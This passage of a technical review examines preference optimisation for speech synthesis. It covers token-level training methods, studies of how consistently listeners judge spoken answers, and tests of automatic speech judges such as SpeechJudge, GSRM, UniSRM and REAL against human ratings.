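$$m = \beta\left[\sum_i I^w_i \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i})} - \sum_i I^l_i \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}\right]$$

This matches how Yao and colleagues describe their method, but their printed formula multiplies each mark by a term that contains the margin of the whole sequences. Taken literally, the formula would give more weight to outputs with more marked tokens and would still push every token.

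With 1,000 training utterances, FPO reduced CosyVoice's error rate from 8.26% to 3.92% on Chinese and from 6.97% to 3.15% on English. Utterance-level DPO reached 7.76% and 6.54% with the same amount of data, and needed 5,000 utterances to reach 4.14% and 3.85%. In a blind comparison, listeners preferred FPO in 44.2% of cases and utterance-level DPO in 28.7%. Speaker similarity and predicted MOS hardly changed, as one would expect from training on local faults, and another utterance-level method, RIO, did better on both. The training pairs were selected mostly using automatic scores for errors, quality, similarity and duration, while human annotators judged the pauses.

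Yao and colleagues acknowledge that marking segments is laborious. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) proposes TKTO, which finds the important tokens automatically and doesn't need pairs. Working without pairs helps when a model almost always gets a word wrong, because there may be no correct reading to pair with the wrong one. The paper tested TKTO on difficult Japanese and Chinese material with one half-billion-parameter model, and it leaves on-policy training for later work.

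*JoyVoice* also describes its acoustic preference optimization as working at the level of tokens, but the labels apply to whole sequences. The method generates several readings of a text, pairs every reading that has a character error rate of zero with every reading that has errors, and trains on the pairs with the standard DPO loss. If seven of eight readings are correct, the text yields seven pairs with the same rejected reading. If all eight are correct, it yields no pairs. On the version of JoyVoice with separate language and acoustic models, the error rate fell from 1.13% to 0.73% on Chinese and from 1.75% to 1.45% on English. The Chinese figures give a relative improvement of 35%, although the paper's text reports 48.4%.

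A recogniser can also supply a separate reward for each word. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward*, use the attention weights of Whisper, a widely used recogniser. As Whisper processes each word of the text, these weights show which moments of the audio it draws on. The reward for a word has two equal parts. The first is the share of attention within a narrow window around its peak, on the theory that a clearly spoken word produces a sharp peak. The second is

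$$\tanh\big(0.1\,(j_t - j_{t-1})\big),$$

where $j_t$ is the position of the peak for word $t$. This is positive when the peak moves forward and negative when it moves back, as it may after a stutter. GRPO-style training then compares each word with the same word in eight readings, so a stumble on "Thursday" does not count against "coming".

The formula for the second part is flawed because its value keeps rising with the distance between peaks, from 0.76 for ten frames to 0.96 for twenty. A slow reading therefore gets a higher reward than a fast one, and a misplaced pause before a word can raise the reward instead of lowering it.

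The listening results suggest that this did not make the speech sound worse. Ratings of naturalness rose from 4.07 to 4.38 on familiar speakers and from 3.81 to 4.15 on speakers from other datasets. In direct comparisons on familiar speakers, listeners chose the trained model 39.2% of the time and the original CosyVoice 29.7%. The error rate on familiar speakers fell from 5.25% to 3.21%. Without the second part of the reward, it fell only to 4.98%. FPO had a slightly lower error rate on familiar speakers, at 3.15%, but a higher one on the others, at 5.94% compared with 4.54%. Wang and Sun measured errors with a smaller Whisper model, which may share some biases with the one that provided the reward.

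### What the reward leaves out

All of these derivations take a reward or a label as given and show how to train towards it, so they work equally well for a bad reward. Gao and colleagues' method produced more accurate tokens when the reward was for correct words, and when they set a target of 2 out of 5 for sound quality, it produced tokens that the reward model rated as poor.

The reward also limits what a model can learn. JoyVoice's pairs never compare two error-free readings, so they contain no information about which one sounds better. Sun and colleagues reward a low error rate and high speaker similarity, and call both highly correlated with human perception, but they ran no listening test. Under such a reward, a flat reading can score as well as a lively one, because the reward does not measure which of them people would choose or whether they would agree.

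## Studies of how people judge speech

Training on listener preferences works only if one person's choice between two clips helps predict what other people would choose. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compares how well people's choices predict each other's when the same answers are spoken and when they are written.

### The same answers, read and heard

The material came from PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which people rated the answers of 21 language models. Broukhim and colleagues picked 100 user messages with two answers each, and a TTS model called Kokoro read all 200 answers aloud in the same neutral voice. They recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to read or hear the answers. Twelve failed an attention check. The other 94 gave each answer about nine ratings as text and about nine as speech.

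Each participant judged 20 pairs. Both groups read the conversation so far and then received the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, and then picked a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once before they could replay it.

| | Listeners | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.312 | 0.241 |
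| Reliability of the group average | 0.806 | 0.738 |
| Average rating gap when a rater declared a winner | 27.9 | 41.7 |
| Effect of answer length on rating (regression coefficient) | 3.52 | 4.92 |
| Time per pair | 136 s | 79 s |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from raters' habits or chance. Listeners scored slightly higher than readers on both measures, but neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign that people judge less consistently when listening than when reading.

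When listeners picked a winner, the median gap between the two ratings was 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. A developer who turns ratings into preference pairs and keeps only those with a gap of at least 30 points would therefore keep more than half of the readers' decided choices but fewer than half of the listeners'.

### How many listeners a clip needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ raters from the reliability $R_1$ of one:

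$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1 + (k-1)\,R_1}$$

With one listener, $R_1 = 0.312$, so more than two thirds of the variation in the ratings has nothing to do with the answers. Averaging helps because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out while their shared opinion remains. For four listeners,

$$R_4 = \frac{4 \times 0.312}{1 + 3 \times 0.312} = \frac{1.248}{1.936} \approx 0.645,$$

and for nine,

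$$R_9 = \frac{9 \times 0.312}{1 + 8 \times 0.312} = \frac{2.808}{3.496} \approx 0.80.$$

Doubling the group again to 18 would raise the value only to 0.89. A value of 0.75 is commonly considered good, and by this formula, reaching it takes seven listeners or ten readers.

These figures overstate how well raters would agree on preference pairs. They cover ratings across all 100 prompts, and raters agree partly because some prompts received better answers than others. That part of the agreement doesn't help when both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Broukhim and colleagues also found that a single rater's scores favored the same answer as the full panel's 60% of the time for listeners and 61% for readers, compared with 50% for guessing. If one person labeled each of these pairs, about 40% of the labels would contradict the panel.

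### When hearing changes the winner

Listeners and readers favoured the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, barely better than chance. Much of the disagreement could be noise rather than a sign that people want different things when they listen. On a subset of 30 prompts, two random halves of the listeners chose the same winner only 56% of the time, and two halves of the readers did so 54% of the time.

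A statistical model of the individual ratings gives better evidence that hearing the answers changes preferences for some prompts. On average, hearing them did not shift preferences towards either answer. But the model fitted significantly better when the effect of hearing could vary from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about 13 points in the gap between the two answers.

The most extreme cases suggest why. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fishes, one answer gave three facts with explanations and the other gave one. Readers rated the longer answer 82.2 and the shorter one 47.8, while listeners rated them 58.2 and 90.7. One listener complained that the user had asked for a single fact. In another case, a film recommendation was followed by an invented continuation of the dialogue. Readers skipped the extra text and rated the answer 68.4, slightly above the alternative's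 66.4. Listeners had to hear it all and rated the answer 33.7, compared with 75.2 for the alternative.

Context may matter too. When a message made sense only in light of the previous turn, the winning response changed between reading and listening 68% of the time, compared with 35% for self-contained messages. In written comments, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail" more often. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners may focus on whether an answer serves the person and readers on its depth.

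### Length, order and fatigue

Annotators of text tend to prefer longer answers, and a model trained on their choices can learn to pad its answers. Listeners in this study also rated longer answers higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). A plausible explanation is that readers see at a glance which answer is longer and may take length as a sign of effort, whereas listeners have to sit through every extra sentence.

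Answers received an estimated 2.6 points more when they came second than when they came first, with no clear difference between the groups. Text interfaces can reduce such order effects by showing both answers side by side, but listeners have to hear clips one at a time. Replaying the first clip might help, and listeners did this after hearing the second in 23% of trials.

Presenting each pair in both orders to different people cancels the effect in the group average. With only one listener per pair there is nothing to cancel. Broukhim and colleagues recommend sliders over plain choices for this reason, because they hold that nobody can correct a binary choice for order afterwards. This is too strong for a dataset as a whole. If the order is random and on record, the Bradley–Terry model can include a constant $\gamma$ for the advantage of coming second:

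$$P(\text{second preferred}) = \sigma(r_2 - r_1 + \gamma)$$

The correction removes the bias from the estimated rewards on average, though it can't identify the individual choices that the order reversed.

Listeners showed little sign of fatigue. Ratings did not drift over the 20 trials, and listeners found the task about as difficult as readers did, even though their sessions lasted 47 minutes and the readers' lasted 27. However, in a follow-up experiment where listeners also heard the earlier conversation, 10 out of 22 gave nearly the same rating to everything when a single voice spoke both parts, compared with 2 out of 23 when the two speakers had different voices. The monotony of a single voice may have made people stop paying attention, or the first group may have been an unlucky sample.

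### Answers written for the ear

The study tests whether preferences collected on text carry over to spoken answers. Both answers in a pair had the same voice, and participants never chose between two ways of saying the same words, so the study can't show which pace or intonation listeners like.

A follow-up with three other voices on 30 prompts had the same limit. With two of the voices, listeners still declared a winner when the gap was small. The average gap was 36.7 with Chatterbox, whose pitch varied most, compared with 29.3 for the original voice and 41.4 for text on the same prompts. The difference between Chatterbox and the original voice was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Chatterbox also spoke faster.

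Delivery may still have affected how listeners judged content. They rated each clip's sound quality separately, and a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a score 7.8 points higher for the answer. Clearer sound may have made answers seem better, or listeners who liked an answer may have rated its sound more generously.

The answers were also written to be read, so listeners were choosing between two texts that may both have been unsuitable for speech. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had already found that people rated the same answers lower in some respects when they heard them than when they read them. Three people rated each of GPT-4's answers to 80 requests that someone might plausibly make aloud, both as text and as audio, on scales from 0 to 2. Relevance, helpfulness and correctness scored about the same in both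 forms. The score for length fell from 1.70 as text to 1.44 as audio, amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59, and ease of understanding from 1.84 to 1.77. Most of the low marks for length went to answers judged too long.

This result and the finding that listeners rate longer answers higher can both be true, because the studies asked different questions. Cho and colleagues asked whether a single answer was the right length. A listener can find an answer too long and still prefer it to a short one that leaves out something useful.

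Cho and colleagues then collected 20,000 pairs from people who only heard the answers, and used them to train two text models of seven billion parameters, OLMo and Falcon. The best versions combined DPO with examples of good spoken answers in the prompt. OLMo's answers fell from an average of 211 words to 96. Falcon's rose from 45 to 51, and listeners still preferred the trained version, so brevity explains only part of the improvement. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies DPO to the same problem in Japanese, but uses a language model instead of listeners to score the answers.

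Some commercial assistants now give much shorter answers by voice than by text. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports a median of 76 words for Claude's voice interface against 217 for its text interface, and 44 against 404 for Gemini. GPT's medians were close, at 113 words by voice and 118 by text. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, tells its graders to expect two to four sentences per turn. Like the word counts, this standard concerns the content of the answers rather than their delivery.

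### Agreement about delivery

*SpeechCritic* (2026) contains judgements closer to those a TTS developer needs. Raters heard an English utterance and two versions of it in another language, and picked the better version overall. They then compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. On the Spanish test set, three raters were unanimous on 136 pairs and split two to one on 156, so two raters chosen at random would agree 64% of the time. The Japanese test set had 160 unanimous pairs and 116 split ones, which gives 72%. The human data behind SpeechJudge and GSRM, two learned judges of speech, also concern delivery.

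People appear to disagree more about music. For *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) collected 300,000 choices from users of an app that produced two clips for each written request. When team members judged 156 of these pairs, they agreed with the user 60% of the time. They contrast this with an estimated 73 to 77% for text summaries.

The 60% is the agreement between Google DeepMind staff and the people who wrote the requests, who knew what they had in mind, although other researchers have since cited it as agreement between raters. With 156 pairs, its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) reports that at least two of three annotators agreed on 88% of pairs for musicality and 76% for sound quality. These figures can't be compared directly with the 60%, because at least two of three people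 choosing at random between A, B and a tie would agree 78% of the time. The 76% is therefore no evidence of agreement beyond chance.

Preference training can work even when agreement is low. The reward model in MusicRL predicted users' choices only 60% of the time, about as well as the team did. But after reinforcement learning on that reward, raters who had a preference chose the new model over the original 74% of the time. With enough pairs, training can pick up a weak shared preference despite a lot of individual noise. Asking a narrower question may also help, as it seems to have done with FlexSpeech's timing-only pairs.

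In the largest study of what listeners respond to, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) gathered over 120,000 comparisons of seven TTS systems from more than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages. Raters first made an overall choice, which they could not change, and then compared the same clips on six qualities. Expressiveness and intelligibility predicted the overall choice best, followed by liveliness and voice quality. Noise and skipped or invented words mattered less, probably because most of the systems rarely had these faults.

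A model trained on these six judgements in some of the languages predicted the overall choice in the others with 86% accuracy. Anand and colleagues conclude that raters apply similar criteria across languages. The order of the questions weakens this conclusion somewhat, because someone who has just chosen clip A may then mark it higher on everything. Locking the first answer prevents people from revising it to fit the later ones, but the first answer can still influence the later ones.

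### Comparisons or ratings

An absolute rating depends on what else is in the test, because listeners tend to spread their scores over the whole scale however similar the samples are. A MOS of 3.5 can therefore describe quite different speech in different tests. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) investigated this bias in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* by running a series of tests, each with fewer and better systems than the last. According to *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning in crowdsourcing* (2024), asking listeners to choose between two clips avoids this bias and several related ones. *Predicting pairwise preferences between TTS audio stimuli using parallel ratings data* (2022) notes that comparisons are also more consistent, which makes real differences easier to detect.

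Comparisons become more useful as the speech improves. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) observes that two systems close to human quality may have different flaws and still deserve the same mark out of five.

Ratings work well enough when the differences are large. In *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), listeners ranked three clearly different versions of an audio codec in the same order whether they scored them side by side or one at a time. Two readings sampled from the same TTS model usually differ much less. A reasonable compromise is to have people rate both clips of a pair on a slider, which keeps the comparison and records the strength of the preference. Comparing many clips at once is harder. In a survey for *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), 22% of 89 participants called such a test difficult or very difficult.

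### What listening costs

Listeners have to hear both clips from start to finish and remember the first while they judge the second, whereas readers can skim two answers and go back to the sentence where they differ. At the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid, a 136-second comparison cost about 45 cents. Ten thousand pairs with one listener each would take 378 hours and cost about $4,500 before platform fees and rejected work. With nine listeners per pair, they would cost about $41,000, compared with $24,000 for text. Pairs of single sentences would cost less, since most of these answers were much longer.

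Developers also need separate listeners for each language. A fluent reader of Tamil can check a sentence's spelling, but it takes a native speaker to hear that the stress is slightly foreign. Broukhim and colleagues used a panel of listeners who all lived in the United States, 88% of them native English speakers. They warn that rewards based on such a group's judgments could penalize other accents and dialects.

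Judgments of speech, unlike judgments of text, also vary with the listener's equipment. A faint hiss may be obvious on headphones and inaudible on a phone speaker in a noisy room, so two people can disagree because they heard different things. Anand and colleagues required candidate raters to tell a clean recording from a clearly degraded one. This excludes people whose hearing or equipment hides gross faults, but some listeners may still miss subtle faults that others hear.

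Studies can use fewer listeners overall by assigning more of them to the pairs on which opinions are likely to differ. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o models rate the same answers. A single listener chose the same winner as the panel 76% of the time when the model's ratings of two spoken answers were furthest apart, and 52% of the time when they were closest. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two listeners for pairs whose ratings are far apart and three for the rest.

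## Tests of automatic judges against listeners

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than listeners can give. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained a spoken assistant in batches of 320 for up to 2,000 steps, or at least 640,000 responses over a full run. At 30 seconds each, listening to every response once would take more than 5,000 hours. For *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 69 annotators took two months to compare 99,000 pairs of clips, which would cost about $70,000 at market rates.

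Developers train speech models against an automatic judge. They test the judge on pairs of clips by measuring how often it picks the one people preferred, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If people rated the clips instead, developers compute the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings, which is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one.

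### Predicted opinion scores

Developers typically train a predicted-MOS model, such as UTMOS, by minimising the squared difference between its output $s_\phi(a)$ for a clip $a$ and listeners' average rating $m_a$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(s_\phi(a) - m_a\big)^2$$

These models run quickly and need neither the text nor a reference recording, so they make convenient rewards, as UTMOS did for DLPO.

Automatic quality predictors such as UTMOS and DNSMOS are poor at telling which of two modern synthetic clips people prefer. On 1,000 pairs from the SpeechJudge data, UTMOS scored the preferred clip higher 53.7% of the time and DNSMOS 57.9%. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so UTMOS was barely above chance. On 498 other pairs, *UniSRM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 50.2% for UTMOS and 49.8% for DNSMOS. On synthetic conversations, Shen and colleagues found slight negative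 correlations with listeners' ratings, −0.17 for NISQA and −0.19 for UTMOSv2, the successor to UTMOS.

Part of the problem is the ratings these models learn from. *NaturalSpeech* (2022) describes TTS systems whose MOS came close to the 4.52 that listeners gave human recordings, but listeners clearly preferred the recordings when they heard the two side by side. A network trained on the ratings gets nearly the same target for both, so it has little chance to learn the difference.

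The squared-error loss adds to this. If listeners rated two clips 3.2 and 3.8 but the network's features do not separate them, the loss is smallest when the network outputs 3.5 for both. Shen and colleagues trained a predictor on their own ratings. On held-out dialogues, it had a lower squared error than GSRM (0.228 against 0.332) but also a slightly lower correlation with listeners (0.384 against 0.401). When they trained GSRM by reinforcement learning with a penalty for distance from the human rating, it learned to give almost every clip the same score, and its correlation with listeners fell to 0.012.

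Accuracy also drops on unfamiliar speech. The same predictor's correlation fell from 0.384 to 0.236 on dialogues from a different Meta model. Wang and colleagues reported that DNSMOS, which was trained on noise-suppressed recordings, had a correlation of 0.30 with ratings of voices from past speech synthesis challenges but only 0.05 with ratings of newer neural TTS. Another of their tests paired an actor's original recording, always the right answer, with an alternative that had the wrong words, the wrong emotion or a synthetic voice. UTMOS picked the original in only 33% of the English pairs, probably because many of the synthetic clips were cleaner.

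### Judges that compare two clips

SpeechJudge asked annotators to compare clips instead of rating them. Six TTS systems produced the clips in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. The systems imitated ordinary, emotional, accented and whispered voices, and characters from a video game. Two annotators compared each pair for naturalness on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and a third joined if they disagreed. With ties left out, two annotators chosen at random agreed 69.0% of the time.

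Zhang and colleagues noticed that a clip with many wrong words tended to lose comparisons, however natural its intonation. They therefore kept only pairs whose word error rates differed by less than 12 percentage points, and trained on 42,000 of them. The 1,000 test pairs came only from pairs on which all the annotators agreed.

Two judges were built from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio as well as text. The simpler one has an extra layer that gives each clip a single score. It was trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula and picked the preferred clip in 72.7% of the test pairs.

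The other is a generative reward model. It writes an analysis of prosody, pacing and articulation, then scores each clip out of ten. The team first had Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash write such analyses for all 42,000 training pairs. Its verdicts matched the annotators' on 25,000 pairs, and the team trained the judge to imitate its analyses of those pairs. The team used the other 17,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. The judge wrote eight analyses of each pair and received a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the annotators' and −1 for each that did not.

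This judge reached 75.3% after the imitation stage and 77.2% after reinforcement learning. Taking the majority verdict of ten analyses raised this to 79.4%. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 69.1% and the original Qwen model 60.6%. The reward depended only on the verdict, not on whether the analysis was correct. Speech researchers rated the analyses 2.17 on average on a three-point scale, where 2 meant that the general tendency was correct but the details were coarse or partly wrong.

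### Reasoning from acoustic features

GSRM scores one recording at a time, like a predicted-MOS model, but generates an explanation before the score. Shen and colleagues collected 31,000 expert ratings of synthetic dialogues, each about 50 seconds long. An average of 6.8 people rated each recording for human-likeness and for six narrower qualities, such as intonation and pacing.

To prepare the training examples, software aligned the audio with its transcript and kept only the vowels, which carry most of the prosody. It measured each vowel's pitch, loudness and duration and converted these measurements into labels from "very low" to "very high". GPT-4o used the labels to write notes on each utterance, for example that a very high pitch on one word might sound unstable. Finally, it received the human ratings and wrote an explanation that led to them.

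GSRM is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B trained to produce the notes, the explanation and the ratings from the audio alone, so its remarks about pitch are predictions, not measurements. Its explanations also do not always support its overall rating. In one published example, GSRM gave a dialogue 4 out of 5 for intonation, 5 for fillers and 3 for pacing, but only 2 overall, which matched the listeners' score.

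The notes seem to help. Without them, the correlation with listeners fell by about 0.08, and without the pitch features it fell by more than 0.12. With 16 scores averaged for each recording, GSRM reached a correlation of 0.401 on held-out dialogues from the TTS system it had trained on, and 0.465 on 490 dialogues from another Meta model, which can listen and talk at the same time. Gemini-2.5-Pro's correlations on the two sets were only −0.05 and 0.14 when it was given the audio, but 0.13 and 0.19 when it was given the acoustic features as text. This suggests that its main weakness was picking up the cues rather than reasoning about them.

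### Context and time spans

UniSRM covers four tasks with one model, again based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. It compares two readings of a sentence, rates a single clip on seven qualities, judges whether a delivery fits a described scene, and judges whether a reply fits the spoken conversation before it. To compare two readings, it gives each clip up to ten points for fidelity to the text, similarity to the target voice, expressiveness and naturalness, and picks the clip with the higher total.

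Gemini models labelled the comparisons. For the first task's reinforcement learning and test sets, three people also judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human majority agreed with Gemini. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for the correct verdict and for the correct winner on each quality. Most of the improvement came from the second reward. Accuracy on pairs of readings was 60.2% without reinforcement learning, 60.4% with only the verdict reward and 65.1% with both.

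UniSRM scores much higher on the tasks with context, with 86% for English scenes, 91% for Chinese scenes and 89% for conversations, but these tests contain planted faults, such as a reply with the wrong content or in another person's voice. The conversation test had only 126 items, and choosing the clip with the lower word error rate already gave 84%. The high scores show that UniSRM can detect such faults, which is easier than choosing between two good deliveries.

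REAL, from China Telecom and the University of Science and Technology of China, ties its judgements to moments in the audio. Two audio models analyse a pair independently, and a third marks when each character of the text occurs. A coordinating language model compares the two analyses and, where they conflict, has the models re-analyse a particular stretch of audio. It then writes a report that links time spans to faults, such as a misplaced pause, and the faults to a verdict. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, kept the 11,947 reports whose verdict matched the human label and trained MiMo-Audio, a model from Xiaomi, to write similar ones from audio with a time marker every two seconds.

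REAL reached 84.43% accuracy on pairs with obvious differences and 65.36% on pairs with subtle ones, compared with 68.42% and 53.95% for the original MiMo-Audio. Little of this gain came from the time markers, since removing them lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points on both kinds of pair. Song and colleagues did not compare REAL with a model trained on the same preferences without the reports, so the reports' contribution is unclear. They criticise earlier judges because a correct verdict does not guarantee that the explanation matches the audio. Their own filter also checks only the verdict, although the models' cross-examination may have removed some false claims.

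Testing the judges on each other's benchmarks shows how far their accuracy depends on the material:

| Accuracy (%) | SpeechJudge test (1,000 pairs) | UniSRM readings (498 pairs) | REAL, obvious differences (400 pairs) | REAL, subtle differences (207 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 53.7 | 50.2 | – | – |
| SpeechJudge | 77.2 | 57.2 | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| UniSRM | – | 65.1 | 80.8 | 63.3 |
| REAL | – | – | 84.4 | 65.4 |
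| Gemini | 69.1 (2.5 Flash) | 60.4 (2.5 Flash) | 79.8 (3.1 Pro) | 67.3 (3.1 Pro) |

SpeechJudge's score fell 20 points on UniSRM's pairs. Those pairs are in English, some include a human recording, and listeners judged similarity to the target voice as well as naturalness, so the task was partly different. The obvious pairs in REAL are Chinese pairs from SpeechJudge's test set, and REAL's training data also came from SpeechJudge. REAL's subtle pairs come from four newer TTS systems that were absent from its training data, and every judge scored below 70% on them. With 207 pairs, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, which is too wide to rank the best few judges.

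Choosing the clip with the lower character error rate matched people's preferences on only 6.8% of the subtle pairs. The figure is probably this low because most pairs tied, with no errors in either clip, and the scoring counted ties as wrong.

### One listener or a panel

Shen and colleagues write that GSRM approaches the consistency of human raters. To measure that consistency, they randomly split each dialogue's raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The correlation was 0.533 for the first set of dialogues and 0.532 for the second. They treat these values as an upper limit for any automatic judge.

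The real limit is higher. GSRM's scores were compared with the average of all raters, which is more reliable than the average of half of them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the full panel is

$$R = \frac{2 \times 0.533}{1 + 0.533} \approx 0.695.$$

An automatic judge that predicted the raters' shared opinion exactly would correlate at $\sqrt{0.695} \approx 0.83$ with the panel's average. GSRM's correlations are much lower, at 0.40 and 0.47.

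GSRM is about as good as one extra listener, assuming that the raters' errors are independent. With 6.8 raters per dialogue, the same formula gives a reliability of about 0.25 for one rater, so one additional listener would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.695} \approx 0.42$ with the panel. For the second set, which had at least five raters per dialogue, this correlation is at most 0.47. GSRM's agreement with listeners is useful for training, but much lower than a panel's.

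SpeechJudge reached 77.2% accuracy on a test containing only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. Two annotators agreed 69.0% of the time, but that figure covers all the pairs without ties. Nobody measured how often a new listener would agree with the annotators on the unanimous pairs, so these results don't show that SpeechJudge outperforms people.

*SpeechCritic* shows how much such filtering matters. After training on machine-written verdicts, its judge matched the human majority on 81.8% of the pairs on which three listeners agreed and 52.2% of those on which they split two to one. The difference is relevant to GRPO because the outputs in a group may often be as hard to tell apart as the split pairs.

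A single listener in that study matched the panel's majority 85.8% of the time, and all eight off-the-shelf models tested scored lower. But the majority included the listener's own vote. Three people guessing at random would each match their majority 75% of the time, so 85.8% is weaker agreement than it seems.

REAL's subtle pairs allow a stricter comparison. Ten annotators judged each pair, and Song and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least seven agreed. A randomly chosen annotator therefore matches the label at least 70% of the time, though the label again includes that annotator's own vote. No model reached 70%; the best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, scored 67.6%.

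The choice of label can also change how well the same judge scores. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations between several speakers, an automatic judge's agreement across six qualities ranged from 65% to 73% with individual annotators and from 66% to 82% with the majority label.

Judges are better at ranking whole systems than individual clips, because errors on individual clips partly cancel out. REAL ranked the four newer TTS systems in the same order as people did, and its predicted win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual ones, though four systems is a very small sample. However, it underestimated Qwen3-TTS's win rate by 14.6 points and overestimated OmniVoice's by 13.4. A developer can use such a judge to screen systems, but training depends on its judgments of individual clips.

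### Languages, accents and shortcuts

SpeechJudge is more accurate on Chinese than on English. For ordinary voices, it matched the annotators on 85.4% of pairs when both the voice sample and the text were Chinese, and on 69.8% when both were English. The annotators agreed with each other 74.4% of the time on Chinese and 61.7% on English. All of them worked in China. Those who judged the English clips had passed an English proficiency test, but most were native Mandarin speakers. A model trained on this judge's English verdicts would therefore learn what second-language listeners find natural, which may differ from what native speakers prefer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The other judges also have narrow coverage, as REAL handles only Chinese texts and UniSRM's test leaves out heavy accents.

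SpeechJudge was no less accurate on accented voices (81.6%) than on ordinary ones (79.0%). The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 87 accented pairs, which would give a margin of error of about eight points. Accuracy here also means agreement with the annotators, so it would not show a bias they share with the judge, such as rating Indian-accented English lower. None of the four projects' main results separate male from female voices, so a gender bias could easily go unnoticed.

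An audit that *SpeechCritic* summarises found that automatic judges rely more than people do on loudness, rich content and emotional delivery, and that their explanations rarely mention these influences. SpeechJudge sometimes wrongly preferred a clean but robotic clip to a lively one with slight background noise, or a perfectly articulated but flat reading to an expressive one with a small slip. It also marked down very high-pitched emotional speech that annotators thought suited the style.

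Judges trained only on synthetic speech may not recognise better speech. Zhang and colleagues paired 500 recordings by two English voice actors with clones from ByteDance's commercial SeedTTS system and counted the recording as the right answer. The Bradley–Terry judge chose it 50.4% of the time. The generative judge chose it 40.8% of the time after the imitation stage and 62.4% after reinforcement learning, with a gap of almost ten points between the two actors. No listeners rated these pairs, and the clones were close to human quality, so some of the supposed errors may be reasonable. Deepfake detectors identified the recording about 99% of the time but scored 47% and 38% on SpeechJudge's test, where both clips are synthetic, so detecting synthetic speech is evidently a different skill from judging naturalness.

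### Speech selected or trained with a judge

A judge does not have to be very accurate to be useful for selection. Suppose that its scores and listeners' opinions follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. Choosing the output with the highest score out of $n$ then improves the average opinion by

$$\rho\, m_n \text{ standard deviations}, \qquad m_4 \approx 1.03, \quad m_{100} \approx 2.51.$$

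With $\rho = 0.4$, the best of 100 outputs would be one standard deviation better than a random one. But the correlation has to hold among outputs for the same input, where it could be weaker than across a whole benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues had a generative judge and a Bradley–Terry judge each select one of 100 readings of each text from the speech-generating part of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Listeners preferred the selected reading to a random one more often than not, and the generative judge did better than the Bradley–Terry judge.

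The team also trained a half-billion-parameter TTS model with DPO in four ways. Two versions learned directly from human-labelled pairs, one from SpeechJudge's and one from INTP, an earlier set about intelligibility. A third used the INTP pairs with new labels from the generative judge. The last generated new pairs during training for the judge to label. Speech researchers then compared each version with the original model on 70 samples:

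| Training | Gain in naturalness | Readings with correct text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% |
| INTP pairs | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 87% |
| SpeechJudge's human labels | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 91% |
| Judge's labels on INTP pairs | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 91% |
| Judge's labels on new pairs | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 90% |

All four versions sounded more natural than the original. The gains are small on a scale where 1 means "slightly more natural", and their margins overlap. The test therefore does not show that the judge's labels worked better than human labels or than pairs chosen for intelligibility, but it does suggest that the judge can replace listeners in training without an obvious loss.

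GSRM's online training produced a much larger effect. Meta's assistant gave four spoken responses to each of 9,200 recorded prompts, and GRPO trained it towards those with the highest GSRM scores. On 50 new prompts, five raters per pair compared the trained model with the original. The trained model won on overall naturalness for 82% of the prompts, lost on 12% and tied on the rest. It also won on tone (74% to 18%), intonation (66% to 16%) and pacing (60% to 10%).

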